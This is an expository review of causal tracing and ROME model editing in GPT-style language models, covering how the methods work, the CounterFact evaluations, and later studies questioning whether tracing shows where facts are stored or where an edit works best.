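# ROME and causal tracing: the claim that language models store facts in particular layers, and how it held up

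## Causal tracing and the claim that facts sit in middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and used them to argue that GPT models store facts in particular middle layers. Causal tracing searches for the parts of a language model that matter when it recalls a fact. ROME changes one fact by altering the weights in one of those parts.

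The ROME paper's running example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, continues with "Seattle". The model has no table of landmarks to consult, so the link between the tower and the city has to be somewhere in its weights, the numbers learned in training. It was an open question whether the link is stored in a specific part of those weights.

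The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Needle" becomes "Need" and "le"). Each token gets a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Every layer updates it by adding two terms:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which in GPT brings in information only from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the MLP module, which processes each token position separately through two weight matrices. The model computes its prediction from the final hidden state of the last token. To affect the prediction, anything it computes about the Space Needle while processing the name must therefore reach the last token through attention.

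Researchers in this area write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

### The argument in four steps

Laid out as premises, the 2022 argument runs like this:

1. Causal tracing finds the hidden states that carry a fact while the model recalls it.
2. Those states get their content from MLP modules in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.
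3. So the weights of those MLP modules store the fact.
4. Editing the weights there changes the fact, which confirms that it was stored there.

Premises 1 and 2 are about what happens while the model runs. They aren't enough to support premise 3, which is about what training left in the weights, so the ROME edit mattered a great deal to the case.

### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs the model on the same prompt three times.

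1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. **Corrupted run.** Right after the tokens become vectors, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject tokens. The noise is large, with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors themselves. The model now works from a garbled subject and usually loses the answer.
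3. **Restored run.** The subject stays garbled, but at one chosen token and layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run. Everything after that point runs without further interference.

If "Seattle" comes back in the restored run, that one state held enough about the Space Needle to bring it back. Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for the run that restores state $h_i^{(l)}$. Then

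$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect, or tracing effect, is how much of that probability returns when a single state is restored.

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects of adding noise and of restoring hidden states over 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, with ten draws of noise for each. The noise cut the right answer's probability from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring hidden states in either of two places recovered much of that loss. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, which is expected because the model's prediction is computed from there. The other, which was a new finding, was the last token of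 the subject, where the effect peaked at layer 15. Restoring one hidden state there recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

To find out which part of a layer was responsible, they restored only the MLP outputs, then only the attention outputs. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. However, these figures come from restoring ten adjacent layers at a time (the tracing window), with each result plotted at the window's centre, because restoring one layer's MLP output did almost nothing. They took this weak single-layer effect as a sign that the information builds up across many layers.

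To pin down the role of the MLP modules, Meng and colleagues ran a further test in which they restored a clean state but froze the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. This cut the restored state's path through the MLP modules above it. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention in the same way produced no such transition. A clean early state therefore helps because middle-layer MLP modules process it, and after that the model no longer depends on them. This is better evidence for premise 2 than the difference between 6.6 and 1.6.

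Based on these results, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that each middle-layer MLP module takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs remembered properties of that subject. In this proposed mechanism, the outputs add up over the middle layers, and attention in the high layers copies the sum to the last token. The paper also conjectures that any one of the middle MLP layers could equally well hold any given fact, because an earlier study had found that exchanging the order of transformer layers changes behaviour little.

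The last subject token was decisive only on average, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* includes exceptions. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". These exceptions make sense if the lookup happens wherever the name becomes informative, which would only tend to be at the last subject token. Traces of two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), looked similar, though attention in the first layers contributed more visibly.

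### What a peak can show

A restored run tests whether a state is *sufficient* to bring the answer back, not whether it is *necessary*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide to the family of techniques that includes causal tracing, illustrates the difference with small logic circuits. If either of two parts can produce the answer alone, restoring either one brings the answer back, even though breaking just one does no harm. If the answer needs both parts, restoring only one does not bring it back.

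They also point out that a clean state at layer $N$ already includes what every earlier layer contributed. So the peak at layer 15 shows that enough information about the subject has arrived by then. It doesn't show which layers supplied it. Premise 1 still holds if "carry" means only that the information is present, but the inference that the fact comes from the layers where it appears depends entirely on the separate MLP experiments.

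### Swapping the subject instead of adding noise

Causal tracing can corrupt the subject by adding noise or by swapping in another subject of the same kind, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They built 145 pairs of prompts, where the two prompts in each pair had the same token length but different answers. They then restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of five layers, once with a noisy subject and once with a swapped one.

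The familiar peak around layer 16 appeared when the subject was corrupted with noise but did not stand out when the subject was swapped for another. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise puts the model into states that never occur in training, which disrupts its internal mechanisms in ways unrelated to the missing fact. Their evidence comes from a task that does not involve fact recall, in which a smaller model, GPT-2 small, has to complete sentences such as "John gave a book to" with the right one of two names. Certain attention heads (the separate units inside an attention module) copy the answer, and on clean prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under noise they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the heads that direct this attention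 fully recovered the model's preference for the right name when the corruption was a swap, but only about half of it when the corruption was noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

They also do not call the noise results illusory or inflated. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak instead.

The peak may also be missing because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, patching between two prompts only reveals the parts of a model that handle the *difference* between them. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks. A part of the model that registers only this shared description would show up under noise but not under the swap. This could explain some of the lost peak, though the experiments don't show how much. In that case, noise would be measuring something real but less specific than the fact "Paris".

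Two other choices in the 2022 set-up turned out to matter, and one is the tracing window. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. When the input was corrupted with noise, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three, five and ten layers. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak. Restoring a block of layers may keep corrupted information from leaking back in between them, or the layers may do jointly what none can do alone. In either case the effect belongs to the whole window, so a peak "at layer 17" from a ten-layer window covers layers 13 to 22.

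The other choice is how to measure success. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer. The alternative is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for the swapped subject's answer. Zhang and Nanda divided the summed MLP effects at the last subject token by the sum at the middle subject tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference. The 0.77 means that the last subject token was no longer the most important part of the name.

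Premise 2 is therefore less clear-cut, even for GPT-2 XL. The severing test still indicates that middle-layer MLP modules help process the subject, but how concentrated that processing is in particular layers and at the subject's last token depends a good deal on how it is measured.

### Rewording one fact

If causal tracing located a stored fact, rewording the prompt should lead to the same layer. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, tried this on GPT-2 XL while demonstrating a graphical tool for inspecting and editing models. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" traced to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. Two wordings for the Space Needle traced to layers 18 and 14.

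These are a handful of examples, and Benz and colleagues say firm conclusions would need a deeper study. They also note that the traces tended to point to a similar region of the model, though not to the same layer.

The two prompts that gave layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL's computation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so everything it computes at the subject tokens in the clean run, including every MLP output, is identical in the two prompts. The four-layer difference can therefore only come from the words after the subject or from the random noise. So a trace at least partly reflects how the rest of the prompt uses the subject's representation, rather than where the model looked the fact up.

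### Newer models

In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had not used the noise version much recently, but model editing researchers still routinely use it to choose layers. *Moir*, an editing method from July 2026, is typical. The paper traces 100 prompts on each of six models and finds that Llama-3.1-8B peaks at layer 4, within a range of layers 2 to 8. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) uses causal tracing, with the Space Needle example, to represent a class of methods it calls the gold standard for localization.

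The broad pattern has held up better in newer models than one might expect from the problems on GPT-2 XL. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using context on both sides instead of predicting the next one. All four showed an early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token, though the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Disabling MLP modules pointed to the same region, which strengthens the finding because that test does not depend on restoring anything.

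The layers depend on the kind of knowledge traced. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) examined rules, such as a formula with its description in words and worked instances. In GPT-J, the causal effect peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and at layers 13 to 15 for instances, all at the last subject token.

The most serious challenge to the role of the MLP modules comes from Qwen models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 100 facts each. GPT and Llama models mostly followed the 2022 pattern. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring *attention* in the earliest layers had a large effect. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) also reports strong attention effects in roughly layers 1 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B, as well as the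 usual MLP effects in the middle layers.

But when Choe and colleagues severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated, the tests gave conflicting results. The table gives the share of the tracing effect that disappeared, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
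| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

Qwen looks just like Llama by this measure. Choe and colleagues suspected that severing does not remove attention's influence, because information can flow around a blocked layer. So they ran a third test, which zeroes the output of five consecutive layers at the last subject token and counts how many of the model's top 50 tokens still relate to the subject. In this test, early attention mattered a lot in Qwen, and they concluded that Qwen models store a substantial portion of their facts there.

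I don't think the storage part follows, and the reason is mundane.

Early attention gathers the pieces of a name such as "Space Needle" onto its last token, and the model can't look up the name until this happens. Without early attention, the MLP modules receive "le" without the rest of the name, so recall would collapse even if attention stored no facts. The large MLP drops in the Qwen rows fit this reading well.

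Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers a model needs to retrieve a fact. They used 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise. They froze the subject's representation at one layer, fed it to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the answer. On average this was layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen. The early-to-middle timing reported in 2022 therefore holds up under a method that avoids the noise problem.

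Then they searched for a minimal set of layers. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they gave the layers outside the set activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed those layers to process Merkel. Most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent ones. In Llama, 33.1% of the sets had a gap of at least one layer, compared with 78.6% in Qwen. In about 80% of cases a different set also worked, usually a longer and deeper one.

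Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view of facts as stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". Their layers include attention as well as the MLP module, so the result concerns depth and leaves open how much each component contributes. They also cannot tell whether a model ever uses the backup routes without intervention.

The result also fits poorly with the 2022 conjecture that any one middle MLP layer could store any fact. Facts learned in training mostly seem to need several layers working in sequence, and the alternatives are other sequences rather than single layers. A weaker version of the conjecture could still be true, in which one layer is enough to write a new fact into the model even though the old one was never stored in a single layer.

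## How a ROME edit rewrites one fact, and how its success was measured

Meng and colleagues tested whether middle-layer MLP modules store facts by changing the weights of one module and checking whether the model then behaved as if a different fact were true. ROME is the procedure that computes the weight change.

### The weight matrix as a memory

An MLP module has two weight matrices. The first expands the hidden state into a longer vector, which passes through a simple nonlinear function. The second, $W$, turns the result into the module's output. Meng and colleagues treat $W$'s input as a key and its output as a value. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key represents the tower, and the value is the information the module adds about it.

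Any matrix can serve as a memory of this kind. To store a list of key-value pairs, one chooses $W$ to minimize the total squared error between $W$ times each key and that key's value. To add a new fact, one finds a matrix $W'$ that maps one chosen key exactly to a new value while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible.

### From a sentence to a weight change

ROME first needs a key for the subject. The model's state at the last subject token depends on the words before it, so a key taken from one sentence might not fit another. Meng and colleagues therefore put short random texts in front of the subject and average the keys that result:

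$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject and the $x_j$ are random prefixes generated by the model. The number of prefixes is given as 50 in the main text and 20 in the appendix. Leaving them out lowered ROME's overall score, explained below, from 89.2 to 86.1.

The second step is to find the value. Nobody knows in advance which vector would mean "is in Paris", so ROME searches for one by gradient descent. The weights stay fixed during the search. ROME replaces the module's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ to make two quantities small:

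$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \quad\text{and}\quad D_{KL}\big(P_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

The first term is small when the model gives the new answer $o^*$ to the prompt $p$. The second term compares how the edited and original models continue a prompt $p'$ such as "Space Needle is a", and it is small when the edited model still describes the subject as the same sort of thing. The second term doesn't always preserve that description. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

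The last step inserts the pair $(k, v)$, where $v$ is the vector that the search found:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

$v - Wk$ is the difference between the desired value and the one $W$ currently returns for $k$. The matrix $C$ is the sum of $kk^T$ over the keys that occur in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by $k$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W'k = v$, so the edited matrix maps $k$ exactly to $v$. The update is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

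The formula also gives the effect on any other key $x$:

$$W'x - Wx = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^T C^{-1} x}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

The edit moves every output along the same line, and the fraction determines how far. The fraction is 1 for the edited key and close to 1 for nearly identical keys, so editing one subject also changes the outputs for subjects that the module encodes in nearly the same way.

The published derivation assumes that $W$ is already the best least-squares memory for its old keys and values. The same formula follows without that assumption if we choose the edit that minimizes the average squared change in the matrix's outputs over ordinary text. ROME can therefore compute an update for an MLP matrix whether or not the matrix ever stored the fact.

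### A two-dimensional illustration

The numbers here are invented. Suppose ordinary text contains three keys, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The edit should make $(1,0)$ return $(0,1)$ instead. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' - W = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0.5\\ 1 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.5\\ 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

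The edited matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, as required, and leaves $(1,2)$ unchanged. But it also makes two unintended changes, moving $(0,1)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(0.5, 1.5)$.

A cruder edit could change only the first column of $W$. That would leave the output for $(0,1)$ unchanged but move the output for $(1,1)$ all the way to $(0,2)$. The total squared error on these two keys is 2 for the cruder edit and 1 for ROME, because $C$ records which keys are in use and ROME's update uses it to spread the error. Real keys have thousands of entries, which leaves much more room to avoid collisions.

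### The CounterFact scores

To measure success, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its three main scores compare the probability of the new answer (Glasgow) with that of the true one (Ankara):

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable on the prompt used for the edit.
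- **The paraphrase score** is the same share on reworded prompts, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in".
- **The neighborhood score** uses prompts about other subjects that share the true answer, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, which really is based in Ankara. It is the share on which the true answer stays more probable.

The test uses neighbors close to the edited subject because spillover is most likely there. An earlier benchmark, zsRE, used unrelated facts instead and detected little damage. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so good results on two can't make up for a bad result on the third.

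On 7,500 CounterFact records, GPT-2 XL scored as follows:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning here means ordinary training of one layer's MLP weights on the new statement, and the constrained version caps how far any weight may move. MEND uses a second neural network, trained in advance, to turn gradients into edits. Constrained fine-tuning mostly left neighboring facts unchanged but often failed on reworded prompts, while plain fine-tuning mostly worked on reworded prompts but often changed neighboring facts. ROME did well on both, and its neighborhood score was less than three points below that of the unedited model.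 After a ROME edit, the new answer's probability exceeded the true answer's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompt and 62.7 points on paraphrases.

Text the edited model generated freely gave a similar impression. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie worked with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as the unedited model had. After MEND's edit, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist.

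Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts about 50 edited facts. The volunteers rated ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they did text from constrained fine-tuning. They found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, though the two methods had scored almost the same on the paper's automatic fluency measure, which detects repetition.

### Why the edits seemed to confirm the tracing

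Meng and colleagues then repeated the edit at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalization peaked at layer 18, inside the region that causal tracing had identified. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized badly or damaged neighboring facts.

Meng et al. took the success of ROME's edits as confirmation of their causal tracing results, because intervening on activations and intervening on weights both pointed to the same part of the model. They concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

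The researchers also edited attention weights at layer 33, where attention had its largest tracing effect. After an edit moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model could repeat the new location on the original prompt, but when asked what the tower was, it still called it a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome. The attention edit may have generalized poorly because of the method rather than the location, since it used constrained fine-tuning, which also generalized poorly on MLP weights.

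The layer-by-layer match is better evidence, but it is a match between averages, so it doesn't show whether a fact whose trace peaks at a particular layer is also easiest to edit there.

### The limits that the authors stated

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool for studying how models store knowledge. It edits one fact at a time, and they did not intend it for large-scale updates. (They developed a separate method, MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers, for making many edits at once.)

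Edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", and changing both takes two edits. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They also warned that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new details that have no basis.

### When the edited subject appears in the prompt

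CounterFact's neighborhood prompts never mention the edited subject. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) made the test stricter by putting the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt. For example, a model edited to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux would be given that statement, followed by "The native language of Montesquieu is" for it to complete.

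| GPT-2 XL | Original neighborhood score | With the edited statement in front |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |

The unedited model also does worse, probably because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. That explains part of ROME's drop, but ROME still scores 38 points below the unedited model, while constrained fine-tuning scores 14 points below it, which reverses the ranking of the two methods. In GPT-J, the gap between ROME (0.33) and the unedited model (0.63) was smaller.

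Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such intrusions "loud facts". In their example, GPT-2 medium (a smaller version of the model) was edited to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentions the Louvre, the edited model also outputs that Obama was born in Rome.

This kind of side effect doesn't appear in the toy matrix, where damage came from other keys resembling the edited one. Here the edited subject is in the prompt, so the module outputs the new value, which the search optimized to make the model produce "Rome". Later tokens can then pick up that value through attention, even when the question is about someone else. This is the most likely explanation, but the experiment did not trace the route.

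### Facts that follow from the edit

In one of the 2022 examples, an edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, and GPT-2 XL then wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. The model was apparently combining the new location with what it had already learned about Scotland, not just repeating the new fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, measured how reliably edited models do this.

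Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits with questions about related facts. They counted only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had got right before the edit. The table shows ROME's accuracy on GPT-2 XL, with examples for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

| What the question tests | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling | 26.5% |
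| A further fact about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| The subject under a description | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| A fact that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6% |

ROME did much better with alternative names. For "Prince Roger Nelson" and other aliases, accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting.

The Darrieux edit is an example of the third kind of failure. The edited GPT-2 answers "English" when the prompt contains the actress's name, but still answers "French" when the prompt describes her through a film she appeared in. The edit only takes effect where a token produces a vector close to the stored key, and a description of the film doesn't seem to produce one.

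Small models are bad at multi-step questions even without editing, so some of these failures might have little to do with ROME. Cohen and colleagues therefore compared ROME with a baseline that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". Averaged over the benchmark, this baseline beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. These models could work out many consequences of a fact given in the prompt that they missed when ROME had written the fact into the weights.

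The logical failures are less damaging to the claim about storage than they look, because if a model stores related facts separately, a precise edit to one should leave the others alone. This doesn't excuse the failures in the last row of the table, since those facts should not have changed. ROME replaces the module's entire output for the subject's key, and only the "is a" prompt protects the subject's other facts, so the edit may erase other information the module contributed about Prince. Outright errors were also common. Of 200 failures by ROME on GPT-2 XL, 42% were wrong objects or unrelated text, 31% were non-answers such as "unknown", and 27% were the old answer.

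The problem persists in newer models. Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *COMPKE*, tested single edits with questions that combine several facts, such as which cities were locations for both of two films. With ROME, accuracy was 15% on Qwen2.5-3B, 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and 16% on Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the low accuracy reflects the difficulty of the questions, because the researchers screened the underlying facts with GPT-3.5 rather than with the models they edited. They also found that small models with edited weights tend to give the new answer to any related question, which inflates the scores. A 2026 paper, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, continued research on the problem.

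### Letting the model finish its answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used edits for their advertised purpose, correcting a model's mistakes. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and wrote in the right answers where a model had been wrong. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5% when the model had to answer normally, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. ROME fell from 95.5% to 58.5%. (This was a corrected version, because the original code computed the key inconsistently.)

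The usual tests in this comparison come from later editing research and differ from those behind the 2022 CounterFact scores. They feed the model the correct answer token by token, so that an early mistake can't lead to further ones, and they cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues varied these conditions separately on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 questions. With plain question prompts, making the model build on its own output lowered ROME's score only from 98.5% to 96.7%. Letting the model decide when to stop, with another language model as judge, lowered the score from 95.4% to 47.8%.

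ROME's main problem in this test was in the text that edited models generated after the new answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and then kept repeating the name. Other answers began correctly and then contradicted themselves. This is a serious fault in a tool for correcting models, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that the edit wrote the fact into the model, because the right answer came first.

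The new facts were also true this time, and ROME had more difficulty writing in true facts than false ones. Under the same realistic conditions, it scored 83.6% on CounterFact's false statements in Llama-2-7b-chat, 25 percentage points higher than on the real corrections. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections one after another, well outside what ROME was designed for, its accuracy dropped to 0.1% on all three models they tested.

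## Whether tracing shows where to edit, and whether editing shows where a fact is stored

Treating ROME's success as confirmation of causal tracing relies on two inferences, and either can fail without the other. The first is that if tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, an edit should work best at that layer. The second is that if an edit at some layer changes a fact, that layer must have stored it.

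### Comparing each fact with its own trace

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, one fact at a time, whether tracing shows where to edit. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP modules, restoring five adjacent layers at a time. Then they used ROME to write a false answer at layer 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 or 28 of the model's 28 layers, starting from the original model each time.

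They expressed both results as fractions. The tracing effect $t$ is the share of the lost probability that comes back when a state is restored. The rewrite score $r$ is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$t = \frac{P_{\text{restored}}[o] - P_*[o]}{P[o] - P_*[o]}, \qquad r = \frac{P_{\text{after}}[o^*] - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}{1 - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}$$

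If tracing finds where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should also have high rewrite scores when edited there. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation was slightly negative (-0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many traces peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 had an average rewrite score of 99%.

To use all the layers at once, Hase and colleagues fitted a regression:

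$$r_{f,l} = \alpha_l + \beta_l\, t_{f,l} + \varepsilon_{f,l}$$

Here $f$ is the fact, $l$ is the edit layer and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The baseline $\alpha_l$ and the weight on the tracing effect, $\beta_l$, can both differ by layer. The baselines alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" reports similar results on GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE dataset, with a ten-layer tracing window, and with tracing effects taken only from the last subject token. Another way of locating facts, setting MLP outputs to zero in a clean run, didn't predict edit success either, so the problems with noise can't fully explain why tracing fails to predict it.

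Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing results matched layer by layer when averaged over many facts, but averages can match even when the results for every individual fact differ. Suppose one fact traces to layer 5 but is easiest to edit at layer 17, and another traces to layer 17 but is easiest to edit at layer 5. Averaged over the two facts, the tracing and editing results match perfectly, with peaks at layers 5 and 17, even though tracing identified the wrong layer to edit for each fact.

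### Edits that nearly always work

One could object that ROME works too well for this to be a fair test. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict.

Editing layer 28 can't affect the answer because no attention comes after it to carry a change from the subject to the last token. The averages for the other layers are all within four points of each other, so most of the 94.7% must come from the contrast between layer 28 and the rest. That figure is therefore poor evidence that the choice among the other layers matters much.

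Paraphrase scores, which apply the same formula to reworded prompts, are a fairer test because the edit layer predicts them much less well. The layer alone explained 27.9% of their variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. Tracing therefore explained only about 3% of the variance that the layer left unexplained. This gain was statistically significant, but it may not be usable, because when Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores, stronger tracing effects were associated with slightly worse edits at most layers.

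Tracing might also fail to predict edit success because GPT-J spreads most facts over so many layers that an edit almost anywhere hits part of the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* therefore tests 74 facts with concentrated traces, in which at most three layers besides the peak reached half of the peak's effect. For these facts, tracing raised the explained variance in rewrite scores from 92.7% to 92.9%, but rewrite scores again have the ceiling problem. Paraphrase scores for these facts would avoid both the ceiling and the spread across layers, but the paper doesn't report them.

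### Changing the task to resemble tracing

Tracing hides the subject with noise and then restores the true answer, whereas a standard edit leaves the subject visible and inserts a false answer. To test whether this difference explained the mismatch, Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks, using ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five for each. For each task, the table shows the method for which tracing helped most and the share of variance in rewrite scores that each regression explained.

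| Task | Goal of the edit | Method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the output that the model gave when noise hid the subject | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less probable | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more probable | Fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
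| Fact Forcing | Produce the true answer even though noise hides the subject | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Fact Forcing is the task most similar to tracing, with the same noisy input and the same target. It showed the largest gain from tracing, 3.2 percentage points with fine-tuning but only 0.3 with ROME. Tracing added almost nothing for erasing a fact, the task where knowing its location ought to help most. Even for Fact Forcing, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

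### What tracing still gets credit for

Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with helping to reveal the role of early-to-middle MLP representations at the last subject token. ROME works better on average at that token than at others, although they note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence for this too.

Their explanation for the mismatch is that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing measures where the model's representations carry a fact during a run, while editing measures where changing the weights can alter the output. The tracing results could therefore be correct without showing where to edit.

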